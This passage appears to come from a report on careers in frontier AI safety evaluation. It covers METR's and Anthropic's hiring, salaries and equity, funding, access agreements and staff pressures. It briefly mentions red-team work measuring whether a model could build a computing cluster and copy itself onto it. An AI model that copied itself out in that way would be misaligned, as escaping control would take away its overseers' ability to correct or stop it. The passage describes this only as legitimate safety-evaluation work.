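METR pays for work tests and trials, subject to visa and other restrictions, and covers travel and accommodation. Payment makes it easier for people who can't afford unpaid leave from another job to take part. An older form for general enquiries, still on METR's jobs site in June 2026, describes a more demanding process of one to three tests, the first of which may take up to three hours for some roles, and ideally a trial of one to four weeks. Someone with a full-time job could probably arrange two days away but might have to resign to do a month-long trial.

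Work tests suit this field because it has few standard qualifications. Seeing whether an applicant notices a scoring mistake in a transcript can reveal more about them than a computer science degree, and this kind of test gives people from unusual backgrounds a fair chance. But a short test can't show whether someone will still be careful after six months of reading transcripts, or whether they will report unwelcome findings to a developer.

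Anthropic puts more emphasis on motivation in its application forms. For the 2025 engineering post, it asked applicants why they wanted to work there and noted that great answers are often 200 to 400 words long. It also told them not to use AI assistants at any stage of the application, but by 2026 it was directing applicants to guidelines on how they could use AI.

Location and immigration rules can exclude people with the right skills. Heaton worked from London in 2025, but Anthropic's two 2026 Frontier Red Team posts are only for people who live in San Francisco or will move there before they start. METR's technical staff work in its Berkeley office three to five days a week. As a nonprofit, METR can usually sponsor foreign staff for an H-1B, a US visa for skilled workers, without entering the annual lottery that most companies face. Anthropic also sponsors visas, but can't for every role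 and candidate.

### Ways into the field

People can practise much of this work without joining an evaluator. UK AISI's Inspect is free to use, and in 2026 METR open-sourced Hawk, its software for running Inspect evaluations on a very large scale. Other organisations now use Hawk, including at least one government unit. Anthropic counted experience with Inspect or Promptfoo, another evaluation tool, as an advantage for applicants to its evaluation engineering roles. An applicant could use these tools to build a small, harmless evaluation, test several public models, and publish the transcripts with an account of what went wrong. This project would demonstrate most of the skills in the previous table except discretion.

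Evaluators have sometimes paid outsiders to help create test tasks. In December 2023, METR offered a bounty for difficult tasks to test AI agents. It accepted rough ideas and detailed specifications as well as finished, tested software. A bounty lets someone contribute without a long commitment and lets the evaluator see how that person works.

Contracting can lead to a permanent job. Between March and June 2026, METR gave full-time roles to some of its strongest infrastructure contractors. It also hired researchers from leading doctoral programmes, an experienced chief operating officer and the founder of another nonprofit. Other recruits came directly from AI developers. *Qué es y quién está detrás de METR*, an article on the Spanish technology site Xataka, names Joe Benton, who had just moved from Anthropic, and Josh Engels, who came from Google DeepMind.

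Security specialists can show their skill publicly through hacking competitions and bug bounties, and Anthropic counts both in an applicant's favour. People also commonly prepare through fellowships such as MATS, in which established researchers mentor newcomers, and courses such as ARENA, which teaches technical skills for AI safety research. None of the employers in the table asked for a fellowship or a course of this kind.

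These examples show that each route exists, but not how often it works. Even a published success rate for a fellowship could overstate the fellowship's effect. If a programme accepts one applicant in twenty and most of its fellows later find jobs in the field, many might have found those jobs anyway. Comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place would be much more informative.

The field has few vacancies at any one time. On 24 November 2026, the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours listed four open roles at METR on its page *Model Evaluation and Threat Research*, though METR can hire several people through one advert.

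### Pay

The advertised salaries are high, even at the nonprofit. All the figures below are annual, in US dollars, and exclude any shares.

| Job | Date | Advertised salary | Shares in the employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: threat modeller | July 2026 | $325,000 | Yes |
| OpenAI: threat investigator | September 2026 | $230,000 to $385,000 | Yes |
| Anthropic: evaluation engineer | 2025 | $280,000 to $425,000 | Yes |
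| Anthropic: cyber or autonomy specialist | 2026 | $320,000 to $850,000 | Yes |
| METR: researcher | March 2026 | $250,000 to $450,000 | No |
| METR: researcher | June 2026 | $285,548 to $503,116 | No |
| METR: infrastructure engineer | June 2026 | $285,548 to $428,581 | No |
| METR: forensic investigator | August 2026 | $402,048 to $578,583 | No |

On salary alone, METR competes well with the developers. Its minimum salary for forensic investigators is higher than the maximum OpenAI advertised for a threat investigator. If its two adverts for researchers describe the same level of job, METR raised its range by 12 to 14% between March and June 2026, and it was willing to pay exceptional researchers much more. Anthropic's salary range for its 2026 specialists is so wide that it gives applicants little idea of what to expect. The top of the range is presumably for senior people, who would also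 set the direction of the research.

Equity can greatly change the comparison. If METR and a developer both offer $400,000 a year, and the developer adds $800,000 in shares that the employee receives over four years, the developer's offer is worth $600,000 a year. It is worth $800,000 a year if the shares double in value and $500,000 if they halve. It falls to METR's level only if the shares become worthless. Employees of a private company may also have to wait for a chance to sell their shares.

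METR offers generous benefits, including 21 weeks of parental leave and matching pension contributions of up to 8% of salary. On a $400,000 salary, the match would be at most $32,000 a year, and US contribution limits would reduce it, so it would be worth far less than the shares in this example.

Equity also gives employees a financial interest in the company whose models they are testing. An evaluator who recommends delaying a release may reduce the value of their own savings, and one who resigns in protest usually gives up any shares they haven't yet received. Anthropic offers to match donations of equity, which may appeal to staff who plan to give much of it away. Those staff would still benefit in one sense from a higher share price, because they would have more to give.

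### Money and people

METR had 20 employees in March 2024, according to TIME. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* (September 2026) cites a Business Insider report that put the number at around 35. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reported that METR had fewer than 50 full-time staff in October 2026.

METR's funding has grown faster. The organisation received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024, and in August 2026 it announced about $71 million in commitments over the previous six months. These figures aren't directly comparable, because donors may pay a commitment over several years. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), for example, announced about $17 million for METR from a $38 million programme shared with RAND. That award exceeded METR's total contributions for the year,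 so METR must have received or recorded part of it in another year.

The $71 million in new commitments is a lot for an organisation as small as METR, but it probably still limits how far METR can expand. If METR employed 45 people at an average cost of $600,000 each, including benefits, it would spend $27 million a year on staff. The commitments would cover that for roughly two and a half years, before any spending on computing or new recruits.

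Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, has said that the organisation struggles to hire because of a shortage of talent, not of money. This is plausible, given how many unusual skills METR wants in one person. But pay affects how much talent is available. *Why eval startups fail* (Liao, 2025) argues that independent evaluation companies struggle partly because people who can build good evaluations can earn more doing something else. It makes an exception for safety evaluation, where some organisations have succeeded. METR's salaries may have made it less vulnerable, but it still can't offer shares.

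Vals AI, a commercial evaluator, builds benchmarks of how well models do the work of particular industries. It grew from eight employees to about 30 during 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August, CNBC reports. Its growth is good evidence that investors expect companies to pay for evaluation, but weak evidence that anyone will pay for tests of whether a model is dangerous.

New laws could increase demand for evaluators before there are enough people to do the work. In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed one bill creating a framework for independent bodies to verify AI companies' safety and another creating a state registry of AI auditors. Kevin Werbach of the University of Pennsylvania told CNBC that the field was "not robust enough right now".

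Embedded evaluation needs more people than testing finished models from outside. In autumn 2026 Anthropic gave six METR researchers access to its internal systems, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Those six are about an eighth of METR's full-time staff. Teams of six at all four companies in METR's Frontier Risk Report would take up about half of METR's staff, leaving the rest to run its other evaluations and investigate incidents.

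### Working for a developer or outside one

Barnes left OpenAI partly because of her temperament. She told TIME that she had been one of the company's most openly critical employees and was "not very good at navigating political things". She thought she would be more comfortable, and more effective, arguing for safety from outside. Someone who is good at persuading colleagues in private might reasonably choose to stay.

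Evaluators who work for a developer have traditionally had much better access than outsiders. They can test a model throughout its training and ask the people who built it about a strange result. They may also have more influence over how the developer responds to their findings. In 2024, Logan Graham, who runs Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, had the job of working out when a model was too dangerous to release. An outsider who finds a weakness can recommend a fix, but usually needs the developer's staff to make it.

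Heaton enjoyed working at Anthropic for more practical reasons. He spent half his time building reliable systems for unfamiliar problems and half on questions such as how much work it would take for a model to build a computing cluster and copy itself onto it. He called it "the best and weirdest job I've ever had". He was writing to attract applicants and had little reason to dwell on the disadvantages, but his description of the work is specific enough to be useful.

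Commercial pressure is one of those disadvantages. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told the Wall Street Journal in 2024 that without hard constraints, companies could easily convince themselves to shorten tests to keep up with competitors, according to Mint. Outside evaluators face this pressure too, because the developer decides when they get the model. SecureBio, for example, had only four days to test GPT-6 Astra.

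Outside evaluators' rights to publish also vary widely. At Anthropic, these rights depend on which of three access levels an evaluator has. UA.News reports that evaluators at the lowest level, including SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish the results. Those at the middle level get more information and may publish without approval. METR is the only organisation at the highest level. Its six researchers have company laptops, office space and tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues.

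Anthropic has given up the right to block METR's reports. It can ask METR to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how Anthropic designs its models. METR can describe in general terms what it removed and say whether it thought the removal was justified. These terms give METR much more freedom than its earlier agreement with OpenAI, under which OpenAI could block conclusions that relied on non-public information.

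Evaluators at METR can now get much of the access that a developer's employees have, with more freedom to publish. However, only six people have this arrangement, and it depends on Anthropic continuing it. For most applicants, the particular employer matters more than whether it is a developer or an outside evaluator. A person who mainly wants to strengthen safeguards will probably have more opportunities at a developer. Someone who wants the public to know about the risks should look for an evaluator with a contractual right to publish, and ask to see the terms before accepting the job.

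People can also move between employers. Benton and Engels both moved from developers to METR, and Dylan Scandinaro went from Anthropic to OpenAI. People who leave a developer for an outside evaluator bring useful knowledge of how developers work, but they may still own shares in their former employer.

### Security and strain

Evaluators can be targets because they have valuable access. After the two attacks on METR in 2026, its staff had good reason to treat account security as part of the research. Its forensic investigators may also have to attack METR's own systems to find weaknesses before someone else does. Both METR and Anthropic warn applicants about people who pretend to recruit for them.

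There is little systematic evidence about how stressful the work is. OpenAI describes its threat modelling as "urgent, fast-paced work", and METR wants researchers who are highly responsive and available. METR also pays towards therapy and medication, but many employers do this, so it isn't evidence that the job harms people's mental health. Some jobs are compatible with family life. Heaton had two children and went into the London office once or twice a week. A forensic investigator who spends weeks at a time at another company might find it harder to combine work and family.

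The clearest account of strain between staff and their employer comes from Mikita Balesni, whom OpenAI dismissed. According to CNBC, he wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to him or to outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed his characterisation. His account was also second-hand, and he wrote it shortly after losing his job.
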